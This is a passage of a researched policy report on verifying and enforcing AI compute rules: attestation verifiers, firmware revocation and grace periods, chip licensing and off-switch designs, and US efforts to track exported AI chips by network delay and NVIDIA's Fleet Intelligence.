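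TrustMee includes working programs for AMD's and Intel's protected environments and for two kinds of software evidence, but none for a GPU. Once running, it took about as long as Trustee to check Intel's evidence and less than 3 milliseconds longer for AMD's, when the host accelerated the cryptography. The main benefit to a regulator would be seeing which code had checked the evidence. The regulator would still depend on the chip maker for endorsements, and probably for the checking program too.

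| Verifier | Who judges the evidence | What still comes from the chip maker | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's service | The chip maker | Everything | The maker judges its own product |
| Cloud provider's service | The cloud provider | Certificates, reference values and revocations | The custodian judges its own machines |
| Relying party's own | The relying party, if it changes any default that sends evidence elsewhere | Certificates, reference values and revocations | It needs skilled staff and current data |
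| TrustMee | Whoever runs it, using a program the policy authorises | The same, and normally the checking program | An authorised program may contain an error |

### From a legal rule to a hash

NVIDIA provides reference values for its driver and firmware. To enforce a rule about AI models, somebody also has to provide reference values for the serving software and the model. For example, if the rule is "only approved models with safety filters may be served", a chip can't measure whether a model is approved or a filter is adequate, so people have to decide and then identify the exact files that qualify.

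| What needs approval | Question for the approver | Who could answer it | What the machine then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Does every request and answer pass through the filter? | Reviewers with access to the code | Nothing yet, since the machine runs the built program |
| Build | Did this program come from the reviewed code? | Someone who rebuilds it, or a trusted build service | The hash of the software image |
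| Model weights | Is this the model that the evaluators tested? | The evaluators, with the developer | A hash of the weights as loaded |
| Configuration | Is the filter on, and strict enough? | The regulator or its technical staff | A hash of the settings, or the settings themselves |

The build needs its own approval because reviewers read source code, while the chip hashes the program built from it. Gloria Z describes two ways to connect the program to its source. In a reproducible build, every tool and library is fixed in advance, so anyone can repeat the process and get an identical file. This is still uncommon because many builds include details that vary between runs. The usual alternative is for a trusted service, such as GitHub Actions, to build the program and sign a statement identifying the source it used. The regulator then has to trust another company, and the regulator's reviewers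 still need to see the source, which AI companies usually keep secret.

Model weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function has no weakness. This could happen if the scheme covered the numbers but not how the model arranges them. It could also happen if the machine took the hash before the weights were converted to a less precise format, which companies often do before use to save memory. That hash wouldn't cover what the conversion does, so the approver would have to hash the final version or approve the conversion program too.

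The configuration can make the rule ineffective even when everything else is correct. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and block those above 0.8. If someone changed the limit to 1, the code and the model would stay the same and the filter would still run on every request, but it would never block anything.

If every change needed approval, ten companies that each updated their serving software once a week would send the regulator 520 builds a year. The regulator could save effort by accepting anything a company had signed, but then it would be back to taking that company's word for what the software does.

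Sadri Sinaki and colleagues demonstrate a partial solution using Kata Containers, open-source software that runs packaged applications inside virtual machines. Its policy file contains fixed rules followed by data that varies between installations, such as the list of permitted applications. Trustee receives only one hash for the whole file, so a harmless change to the list looks the same as a change to the rules. The researchers' program instead hashes the fixed rules separately and compares them with a list of approved templates. It then reads the variable part and reports the permitted applications, commands and debugging settings in a form that can be checked against a policy. A regulator could apply the same idea to safety filters by approving the filtering code once and writing a policy that accepts any limit of 0.8 or below.

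This procedure requires someone with the authority to approve a model or filter. A company can make that decision for its own service. Under a treaty, the parties would have to agree on that decision, and rivals might have to produce the reference values jointly. The approver could record each approved hash in a public log, so that outsiders would notice a secret addition.

### Do any governments check this way?

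Ansari found in April 2026 that compute rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on self-reported figures. None of the three had an independent technical way to verify the figures, confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant training run, or detect a developer that split its training to stay below a threshold.

The three cases differ more than this summary suggests. Only the EU had a compute threshold in force, set by law, and none of the three had a technical check. The US reporting rule that Ansari examined came from an executive order of October 2023, and a later order revoked it in January 2025. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so there was no compulsory compute figure to verify.

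There is no sign that any of them has added one since. The technical obstacles remained in June 2026, when Gloria Z treated accounting for all of a data centre's compute as an unsolved part of verification. NVIDIA's manifests don't fill the gap either, since none contains a reference value for how many operations went into training a model.

Somebody also has to keep the threshold up to date, because even perfect measurement of compute would not fix an outdated limit. Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The EU's law allows the threshold to be changed but has no formula for updating it automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it tenfold, to $10^{26}$, and review it periodically.

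### Withdrawing approval

NVIDIA can revoke approval for one device, for one version of its software, or for everything that depends on a certifying key.

NVIDIA can revoke the certificate for a single GPU, for example if someone has extracted its key. It advises the user to stop using that GPU and get a replacement. An update wouldn't help if the revoked certificate is the one for the GPU's permanent identity.

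To withdraw a driver or VBIOS version, NVIDIA revokes the certificate for its manifest. Every GPU running that version then fails verification, although the hardware itself is sound, and the user has to move to a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked. The verification result lists the certificate status separately for the device, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest, so the user can tell which remedy applies.

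Revoking a certifying key has the widest effect. NVIDIA uses one hierarchy of keys to certify devices and another to sign manifests in CoRIM, one of its two manifest formats. It describes the second hierarchy as a root key with intermediate keys for particular products below it. Someone who stole an intermediate key could sign false reference values for that product. Revoking the key would withdraw all the genuine values it supports, and NVIDIA would have to sign them again before the machines could pass.

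NVIDIA has lost signing keys before, though of a different kind. In 2022 intruders stole a large amount of data from the company. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that the data included two certificates for signing software, and that criminals used stolen credentials to make malware look like NVIDIA's. A plan for revoking a certifying key should exist before anyone needs it, although this theft doesn't show that the keys for AI chips are poorly protected.

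NVIDIA also has a manifest status short of permanent revocation, called "CERTHOLD" in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a list of supported hardware and software combinations. A hold generally suspends a certificate, and the issuer can lift it later. When NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, the verification result includes a warning, which a relying party could use to treat a suspended version differently from one withdrawn permanently.

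Approval can also end without anyone deciding to withdraw it, because certificates expire. NVIDIA tells users to update software if its manifest certificate has expired, and to replace a device if the device's own certificate has expired. If NVIDIA stopped renewing the certificates for an old product, verifiers that follow these rules would eventually reject every working unit.

### How the news reaches a verifier

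Revocation has no effect until a verifier learns about it. Microsoft's *Online Responder Installation, Configuration, and Troubleshooting Guide* describes the two common ways to check for it. An issuer can publish a signed list of revoked certificates, which verifiers download and keep. A verifier can also use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask an online service whether a particular certificate has been revoked.

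NVIDIA's OCSP service has covered the H100's device certificates and the certificates for its driver and VBIOS manifests since the service launched in 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. It returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that saved such a reply could keep accepting a certificate for almost a day after NVIDIA revoked it. If the verifier also checked each machine only once a day, the delay could approach two days. NVIDIA's verification result also has a field that shows whether the reply contains the query's nonce.

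With an online query, NVIDIA also learns which certificate the verifier is checking, and when. This hardly matters for most companies, but a military data centre may not want a foreign supplier to have such a record. Using a downloaded list would avoid creating one.

NVIDIA also controls access to its attestation services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require a key tied to an account, and would slow down requests without a key. It also requires customers to have a commercial licence before they include the services in a paid product. By closing an account, NVIDIA could make verification difficult for a customer without revoking any certificate.

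Some sites have no internet connection, often for security. The local verifier doesn't work there as supplied, because it can't reach NVIDIA's services. It retries, then stops with an error. For these sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the manifests and status replies on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

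Stored copies solve the connection problem but slow revocation. Suppose staff bring new status data to an isolated site once a week. If NVIDIA revokes a version just after a delivery, the site will keep accepting it for up to seven days, and an operator could extend that time by delaying the next delivery. The verifier's policy therefore needs a maximum age for status data, and somebody has to decide what happens when the data is too old. Rejecting every report would stop an honest site when a delivery is late, but continuing to accept reports would let a dishonest site avoid revocation by staying offline.

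The machine under inspection can also deliver the status information. TrustMee lets it attach signed endorsements to its report, so the checking program doesn't need network access. The machine can't alter a signed reply, but it could attach an old one issued before approval was withdrawn. The reply's expiry time limits how long this would work.

### A flaw in 10,000 accelerators

Suppose someone finds a flaw in the firmware of a data centre's 10,000 accelerators. The supplier has a patch ready, and the operator can install it on 1,000 accelerators a day.

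If the supplier or regulator revokes the old firmware immediately, all 10,000 fail their next check and the whole fleet stops. They return to work at 1,000 a day. A ten-day grace period keeps everything running, but the verifier accepts reports from accelerators that everyone knows to be flawed. There are 10,000 of these on the first day, 9,000 on the second, and 1,000 on the last. Counting each accelerator as one machine, and assuming that each day's patches take effect at the end of the day, the total is

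$$10{,}000 + 9{,}000 + \dots + 1{,}000 = 55{,}000\ \text{machine-days}.$$

Immediate revocation turns the same 55,000 machine-days into idle time. A grace period of intermediate length divides them between the two.

| Grace period | Machine-days accepted with the flaw | Machine-days idle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55,000 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 days | 27,000 | 28,000 |
| 5 days | 40,000 | 15,000 |
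| 10 days | 55,000 | 0 |

Most of the exposure comes early, when few accelerators have the patch, so halving the grace period from ten days to five reduces exposure by only about a quarter. Patching faster, at 2,000 accelerators a day, helps more. It finishes the work in five days and cuts total exposure from 55,000 to 30,000 machine-days without stopping any accelerators.

At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each accelerator, 55,000 idle machine-days would cost about $4 million. If the patch took two weeks to write, immediate revocation would add 140,000 idle machine-days before the first accelerator could return to service.

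The exposure can also be measured in compute. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, the speed in Gloria Z's example, one accelerator performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. A total of 55,000 machine-days therefore allows about $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly five times the strict threshold in the treaty proposal she discusses. At full speed the fleet would pass that threshold early on the second day. Under such a treaty, even a short grace period could be long enough for a forbidden training run, if the flaw let the operator hide it.

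The decision to withdraw approval immediately or allow a grace period should depend more on whether a flaw allows false measurements than on the size of the fleet. Some flaws let an attacker read a customer's data but don't allow false measurements. The regulator's evidence remains sound, and the customers may be the best judges of how long they can wait for a fix. Other flaws let an operator report approved software while running something else. A successful check is then almost no evidence of what is running, so a grace period suspends verification even though machines keep passing the checks.

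Gloria Z argues that once a patch exists, everyone should immediately consider machines on older versions insecure. This seems right for flaws that allow false measurements, particularly in verification between countries. But rejecting a machine's report doesn't always require stopping the machine. Birkholz and colleagues list milder responses, such as reducing its access or flagging it for repair. An unpatched accelerator could continue with work that an inspector can check by other means, while the operator keeps it out of large training runs.

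Updates carry their own risks, which is a reason not to force 10,000 of them at once. An operator that has to update everything in one night can't try the patch on a few machines first. NVIDIA warns in its compatibility list that one release of its Hopper system firmware could make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up in one protected mode, and it recommends a later release. It also says that customers who install version 1.8.0 or later for secure AI work can't expect support for going back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

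The supplier knows the most about the flaw, and today NVIDIA has the technical means to revoke its own firmware. But it would also have to admit a defect and deal with angry customers. Its revocation would reach every verifier that follows its status service, so a hospital and an AI lab would lose the same firmware version at the same time. The operator would lose money every day its machines sat idle, so it has a reason to call any flaw minor. A regulator has the opposite bias, because it would take the blame for a missed violation but would not pay for the idle machines.

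A reasonable division would have the supplier disclose the flaw and what it allows, while the Verifier Owner, which in a public scheme would be the regulator, sets the deadline. The regulator could publish deadlines for different kinds of flaw before anyone knows whose machines will be affected, with a narrow exception for emergencies. It should also choose the order of patching, or at least randomize part of it. Otherwise an operator could leave the accelerators it wanted to misuse until last.

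By default the operator bears the cost of a flaw it didn't create. Purchase contracts could move some of that cost to the supplier, for instance by requiring compensation for each day a machine sits idle waiting for a patch. This would give the supplier a reason to write patches quickly and make them easy to install, but also to play down flaws, so the regulator would need its own experts to judge how serious each flaw was.

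## Who enforces the rule once a check fails?

A GPU that fails attestation can keep computing unless someone has set up a consequence in advance. Meta's virtual machines shut down after a failed check only because Meta wrote the software that way, and an operator who wanted to cheat would leave that step out.

Enforcement depends on controlling something the operator needs, such as a decryption key, a rented machine, new chips, legal permission, or a chip that still works.

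### Enforcement outside the chip

If a machine fails a check, the owner of a secret model can withhold the model's decryption key, as in the Intel and NVIDIA example. But a machine that passed an earlier check may still have the decrypted model in memory, so withholding the key might have no effect until the machine restarts. This method also protects only that model, and the operator can still load a different one. An AI lab that runs its own models holds the keys itself.

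A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to the whole machine. According to Ansari, a provider can suspend an account, restrict a customer's allocation of accelerators, or refuse to deploy an unlicensed model, and providers already use such controls widely. But a suspended customer can move to a provider in a more lenient country, and no provider can suspend an operator that owns its machines.

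A chip maker can refuse support or new orders. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that owners might have to install firmware with a licence check to keep their warranty. Chips already delivered would keep working without support, though. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation of chips remains useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. A lab that lost access to new chips could therefore carry on for years. Withholding security updates might hurt the lab sooner, but it would also leave flawed firmware on the machines, and an inspector might no longer be able to trust their reports.

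A regulator can fine the operator or deny it a licence for a training run or a chip purchase. Both take time and work only on operators within the regulator's reach. Operators can also avoid rules that apply above a compute threshold. Ansari cites several ways to do this, including transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one and spending the extra compute when the model is in use instead of during training.

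| Who enforces | What they withhold | When it takes effect | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Decryption key | When the machine next needs the key | Operators with another model |
| Cloud provider | Rented machines | On suspension | Owners of their own machines |
| Chip maker | Support and new chips | Over months or years | Operators with enough chips already |
| Regulator | Money or permission | After an official decision | Operators outside its jurisdiction |
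| The chip itself | Computation | When a licence runs out or a rule blocks the work | Owners of chips without the mechanism |

An operator that owns its chips and models and has a friendly government can ignore most of these, which is the main argument for building enforcement into the chip.

### Licences that expire

A chip with a remote off-switch has to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip designed to stop on command is unreliable, because its owner controls what information reaches it and could block the command.

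Offline licensing applies this idea. The permission is a signed file that the owner can carry to the chip by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. Ansari describes a 2024 version from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a GPU falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. But 10,000 GPUs with expired licences would still equal 100 at full speed and, by the arithmetic used earlier for hidden chips, would reach $10^{24}$ operations in about 116 days.

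Petrie's 2024 design stops the chip completely and needs only new firmware. Each of its licences contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.

1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the identity number matches the chip, that the licence number is higher than any used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
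2. If no licence passes, the chip does no computing.
3. If one passes, the firmware records its number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

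Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the H100 probably had the necessary security features, but he wasn't sure about its memory. The chip has to keep a record of used licences that its owner can't alter, and he guessed that it might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. If each licence took one bit, 100 bits would last for just under two years of weekly licences. Monthly licences would need 60 bits for five years, but a regulator that wanted to stop a chip might have to wait a month.

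Owners could also save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. To counter this, Petrie proposes using attestation. Before issuing more licences, the regulator would require a signed report showing that the chip had used the earlier ones.

In this design, the regulator decides who gets a licence, but the chip maker can override that decision. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip maker signs the firmware, so the maker could release a version that accepts someone else's licences or requires none. Petrie argues that makers could distribute licences but probably shouldn't decide who gets them, because they have a conflict of interest, such as wanting to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

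Someone with physical access could attack the firmware check itself. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

Companies already sell products that work similarly. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. NVIDIA offers a licence server that runs inside a customer's data centre with no connection to NVIDIA's licensing portal, so staff download the licences and upload them by hand. These systems protect revenue, so the seller can tolerate much more cheating than a regulator trying to prevent a single forbidden training run could.

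### Thousands of small off-switches

If a chip has its check in only one place, an attacker has only one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

A block generates a random nonce, which the owner passes to the authoriser, perhaps a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and increases its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working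 circuits next to them.

The signature check takes up most of each block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\ \text{per cent}$$

of the chip.

The blocks would be harder to add than their small area suggests. Designers would have to fit them among circuits with tight timing, and auditors would have to confirm that no useful path through the chip avoids them. The nonces also have to leave the site. Petrie estimates that they total about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes, so the estimate fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks. The operators of a secret site might hesitate to send out random-looking data from every chip, because it would be hard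 to tell whether the data contained something else.

Unlike attestation, the main version of the design stores no secrets on the chip, so an attacker who examined every block would learn nothing useful, and nobody has to certify a key for each chip. But anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could license every chip that accepts it, and nobody could replace the matching public key in chips already made, because it is part of the circuit. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign.

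### FlexHEG and local rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, could block particular kinds of work on a chip while letting it run others. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

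To enforce a limit on training compute, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Suppose the limit is $10^{24}$ operations, and three devices have contributed $3 \times 10^{23}$, $4 \times 10^{23}$ and $2 \times 10^{23}$ to a model, for a total of $9 \times 10^{23}$. If the next step would add $2 \times 10^{23}$, the guarantee processor blocks it because the total would exceed the limit. While the total is below the limit, the owner can prove this without revealing the exact figure.

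The enclosure is one of the hardest parts. If the aim is only to detect violations, an inspector needs to see afterwards that somebody has opened it. To enforce a rule, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder gets past the protection. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Those devices were made to protect cryptographic processors, and engineers would have to adapt their protection to AI accelerators, which give off a lot of heat.

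Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. By Epoch AI's figures, older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their usefulness, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Converting the network card into a guarantee processor could be faster, because a data centre can replace that card with one from another manufacturer.

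Engineers have built some early parts of the enforcement hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet all the paper's security requirements. By April 2025 a prototype could take detailed measurements of power use, which is far from blocking a forbidden training run inside a sealed enclosure. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both FlexHEG and embedded off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes.

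Simpler hardware controls are common. The American think tank CNAS (2024) cites as examples the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres.

| Design | Where the check happens | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | In the chip's existing firmware | 3 to 6 months to develop | One check to attack, and the chip maker can replace it |
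| Embedded off-switches | In up to 10,000 blocks on the chip | Years to design and manufacture | Theft of the authoriser's key |
| FlexHEG, built into new chips | In a guarantee processor inside an enclosure | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | The enclosure, and rules that are hard to define |

### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it keeps working when it can't complete a check, and fails closed if it stops. For a company protecting a secret model, failing closed is usually acceptable, because it only delays use of the model. The choice is harder when the check controls a whole data centre.

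A chip that receives no new licence can't distinguish a network failure from a refusal by the signer. A signed notice of refusal wouldn't help, since the owner could keep it from reaching the chip. The designer therefore has to choose one response for both cases. If the chip keeps running (fails open), an owner can defeat the scheme by disconnecting it from the network, but if it shuts down (fails closed), a network outage can eventually stop an honest hospital's machines.

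Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a backup. Longer licences let accelerators keep running through longer outages, but they also let an operator keep running for longer after the signer refuses to renew. The table shows this for the fleet of 10,000 accelerators from the earlier examples, assuming it runs at full speed and the signer decides to stop it just after issuing a licence.

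| Length of licence | Longest outage it can cover | Operations possible before the fleet stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 3 days | 3 days | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 7 days | 7 days | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 30 days | 30 days | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ |

Only the one-day licence keeps the fleet below the treaty proposal's threshold of $10^{24}$ operations. A licence that covers a week's outage allows six times that amount.

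In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses its unused allowance. With firmware licensing, the site could restart from spare licences stored in advance. The main version of the embedded blocks doesn't allow this, because each licence has to match a new random nonce. If a storm cut both the power and the network, a site using that version couldn't compute until it reached the authoriser again, even if it had renewed its licences that morning.

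If the signer refuses to sign, letting the chip keep running as normal would make the refusal meaningless, but shutting it down gives the signer complete control. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip with an expired licence fall back to a baseline ruleset, which could still let it work in a small cluster, for example, or run a model that the authorities had approved in advance. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights. Owners could rely on it only if nobody could revoke it, so a loophole discovered later would be very hard to close. A model approved as safe might also turn out to be dangerous.

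A check can also be wrong. For example, a memory repair can change a healthy Hopper GPU's measurements, and Petrie acknowledges that faulty security blocks could stop legitimate work. If one accelerator in 10,000 raised a false alarm each day, the fleet would have about one a day. A temporary stop would be a nuisance, but if each alarm blew the chip's fuses, the site would lose 365 accelerators a year, or nearly 4 per cent of the fleet. Permanently disabling a chip is therefore a poor response to a failed software check. It makes more sense for a physical break-in, provided the sensors are very reliable.

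### Who controls the off-switch?

Anyone who can refuse licences to stop dangerous AI work can also stop harmless work. A government with sole control of the licences could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute by declining to renew their licences. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because many states would find it unacceptable for one party to have that power.

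The keys would also attract thieves and saboteurs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a worldwide "pause button", identifies forged licences as a major risk. A thief with a copy of the signing key could run chips without permission, but couldn't stop anyone else's chips while the real signer continued to issue licences. A saboteur could destroy every copy of the key, which Petrie warns would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places protects against this but gives thieves more places to steal the key from. Theft could do more harm with FlexHEG, because a thief with enough keys to approve an update could install rules that stopped the chips.

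Each chip could apply general rules locally, without asking anyone for permission. Petrie and colleagues point out that a ruleset would normally be the same for everyone, so whoever writes it couldn't easily use it against one company or country. The owner also wouldn't have to reveal as much about its work. In their 2024 version of the design, the device would send nothing to an outside party without the owner's review and permission.

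But someone has to write the rules and correct them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, which would be another form of expiring licence. Without compulsory updates, owners could keep using any loophole they found. A permanent limit on what future updates may contain would make compulsory updates less dangerous, but the designers doubt that early versions could include one.

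Local rules also can't cover everything that matters. A chip performs the same calculations to find software flaws whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might also split a large system into smaller models that each stay under the limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that someone could cheat by compromising the manufacturing process, or by using stockpiled or secretly made chips that lack the mechanism.

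The other response is to give up the off-switch and use the hardware only to detect violations. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. Mistakes would also do less harm, since a false alarm would lead to an investigation instead of stopping a data centre. But someone would still have to act on the result, possibly after the damage was done. Terrorists may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it.

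Using a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that detection could be enough to sustain an agreement between states if three conditions hold. Detection must be fast enough that a state breaking the agreement would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race. The states must believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. And they must not value winning much more than 1.5 times as highly as the agreement.

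A rough calculation shows why these numbers go together. If the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, then breaking the agreement is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01,$$

which is almost the same as keeping it. If slower detection raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking it would be worth about 1.2. Detection without disablement therefore works best when it is fast and governments already fear the race. It does little to restrain a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

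Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise called a binding commitment. Owners, rather than an outside authority, would voluntarily lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed period. They couldn't remove the lock early, and other parties could verify it. Owners could still let the lock expire, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants promise to renew some time before the end date. If one failed to renew, the others would have until that date to respond.

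## How does the United States divide these roles in tracking exported AI chips?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying through other countries. In March 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, federal prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send AI chips worth $2.5 billion to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of these chips, but the export controls give it no technical way to locate a chip after the sale.

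Two measures may change this. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign customers to run its monitoring software. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. Neither measure includes an off-switch, so both depend on somebody noticing that a chip is missing and acting.

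### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A delay-based check relies on timing rather than a reported location, because the chip's owner controls the server around it and could falsify the report. The check needs a landmark server, which is a computer whose location the verifier already knows.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
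3. The landmark server stops the timer when the reply arrives, and the verifier checks the signature.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If $v$ is that speed and $t$ is the time for the round trip, the signal has covered at most $vt$ there and back, so the chip is no more than half that distance away. For a round trip of 12 milliseconds (ms), the limit is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{vt}{2} = \frac{200{,}000 \times 0.012}{2} = 1{,}200\ \text{km}.$$

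The owner can delay a reply but can't send it before the nonce arrives, so the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark server. Placing a second computer beside the server doesn't make the chip seem closer, because that computer lacks the private key and has to wait for the chip to sign.

This reasoning fails if someone has extracted the key, because a laptop near the landmark server could then answer for a chip in another country. A cautious verifier would also treat 12 ms as a limit of 1,800 km, since radio links carry signals at almost 300,000 km a second and a state might build one to evade the check.

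Part of the 12 ms is the time the chip takes to sign. If the verifier assumes that signing takes 5 ms and subtracts it, the limit falls from 1,200 km to 700 km. But if the owner makes the chip sign in 1 ms, the chip could be 1,100 km away. The verifier should therefore subtract only the shortest possible signing time.

Whether 1,200 km is close enough depends on where the landmark server is. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a 12 ms reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even at the speed of radio. Beijing and Shanghai are both within 1,000 km of Seoul, so the same reply to a server there would not rule out either city. A reply would have to arrive in under 4 ms to rule out the nearest Chinese coast, which is less than 400 km from Seoul.

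A chip that hasn't moved can still reply slowly, because cables rarely run straight and busy network equipment adds delay. For example, the chip might be 1,000 km from the landmark server but connected to it by 1,300 km of cable. The round trip would then take 13 ms even with instant signing, and the chip would fail a 12 ms test. The verifier can reduce such errors by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, or by adding landmark servers.

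A fast reply shows that whatever holds the chip's key was within the distance limit at that moment. It doesn't show what the chip was computing or who was renting it. A separate Commerce Department rule on remote access has applied since 19 November 2026.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it never replies. If somebody keeps a list of exported chips and their buyers, an investigator can then look up who bought the chip and visit them, even though the missing reply doesn't reveal where the chip is.

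### What Fleet Intelligence can and can't do

NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence mainly to help customers run large data centres by monitoring power use, temperature and faults. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent sends its readings to an online service that NVIDIA runs. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects. As designed, the agent only reads data and doesn't change the server's configuration, so NVIDIA can't use it to disable a chip.

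The service attests Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not the older Hopper ones, whose readings come without cryptographic proof. A custodian who altered the agent could in principle fake readings for a Hopper GPU that had left the building. To do the same for a Blackwell GPU, the custodian would need that GPU's key.

A valid signature doesn't establish where a GPU is. The measurements cover its firmware and configuration, which would be the same in Shanghai as in Malaysia. NVIDIA's technical description mentions groups of servers "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location" but doesn't explain how the service would confirm the location. If customers enter it themselves, they could move the servers and leave the old entry in place.

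NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. NVIDIA says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It says the software currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

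NVIDIA hasn't given a timetable for the plan or explained how it will verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will apply.

The figure of 100,000 is also hard to judge without a total. NVIDIA expects its neocloud partners to have eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*. If each accelerator needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that capacity could power four million accelerators, and 100,000 would be 2.5 per cent of them. This comparison is rough because the eight gigawatts include American neoclouds and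 the 100,000 may include other kinds of customer.

As announced, the requirement also doesn't cover buyers who don't rent out computing power, so a front company could avoid it by claiming to want the servers for its own research.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The fullest recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he proposed for the defence bill in June.

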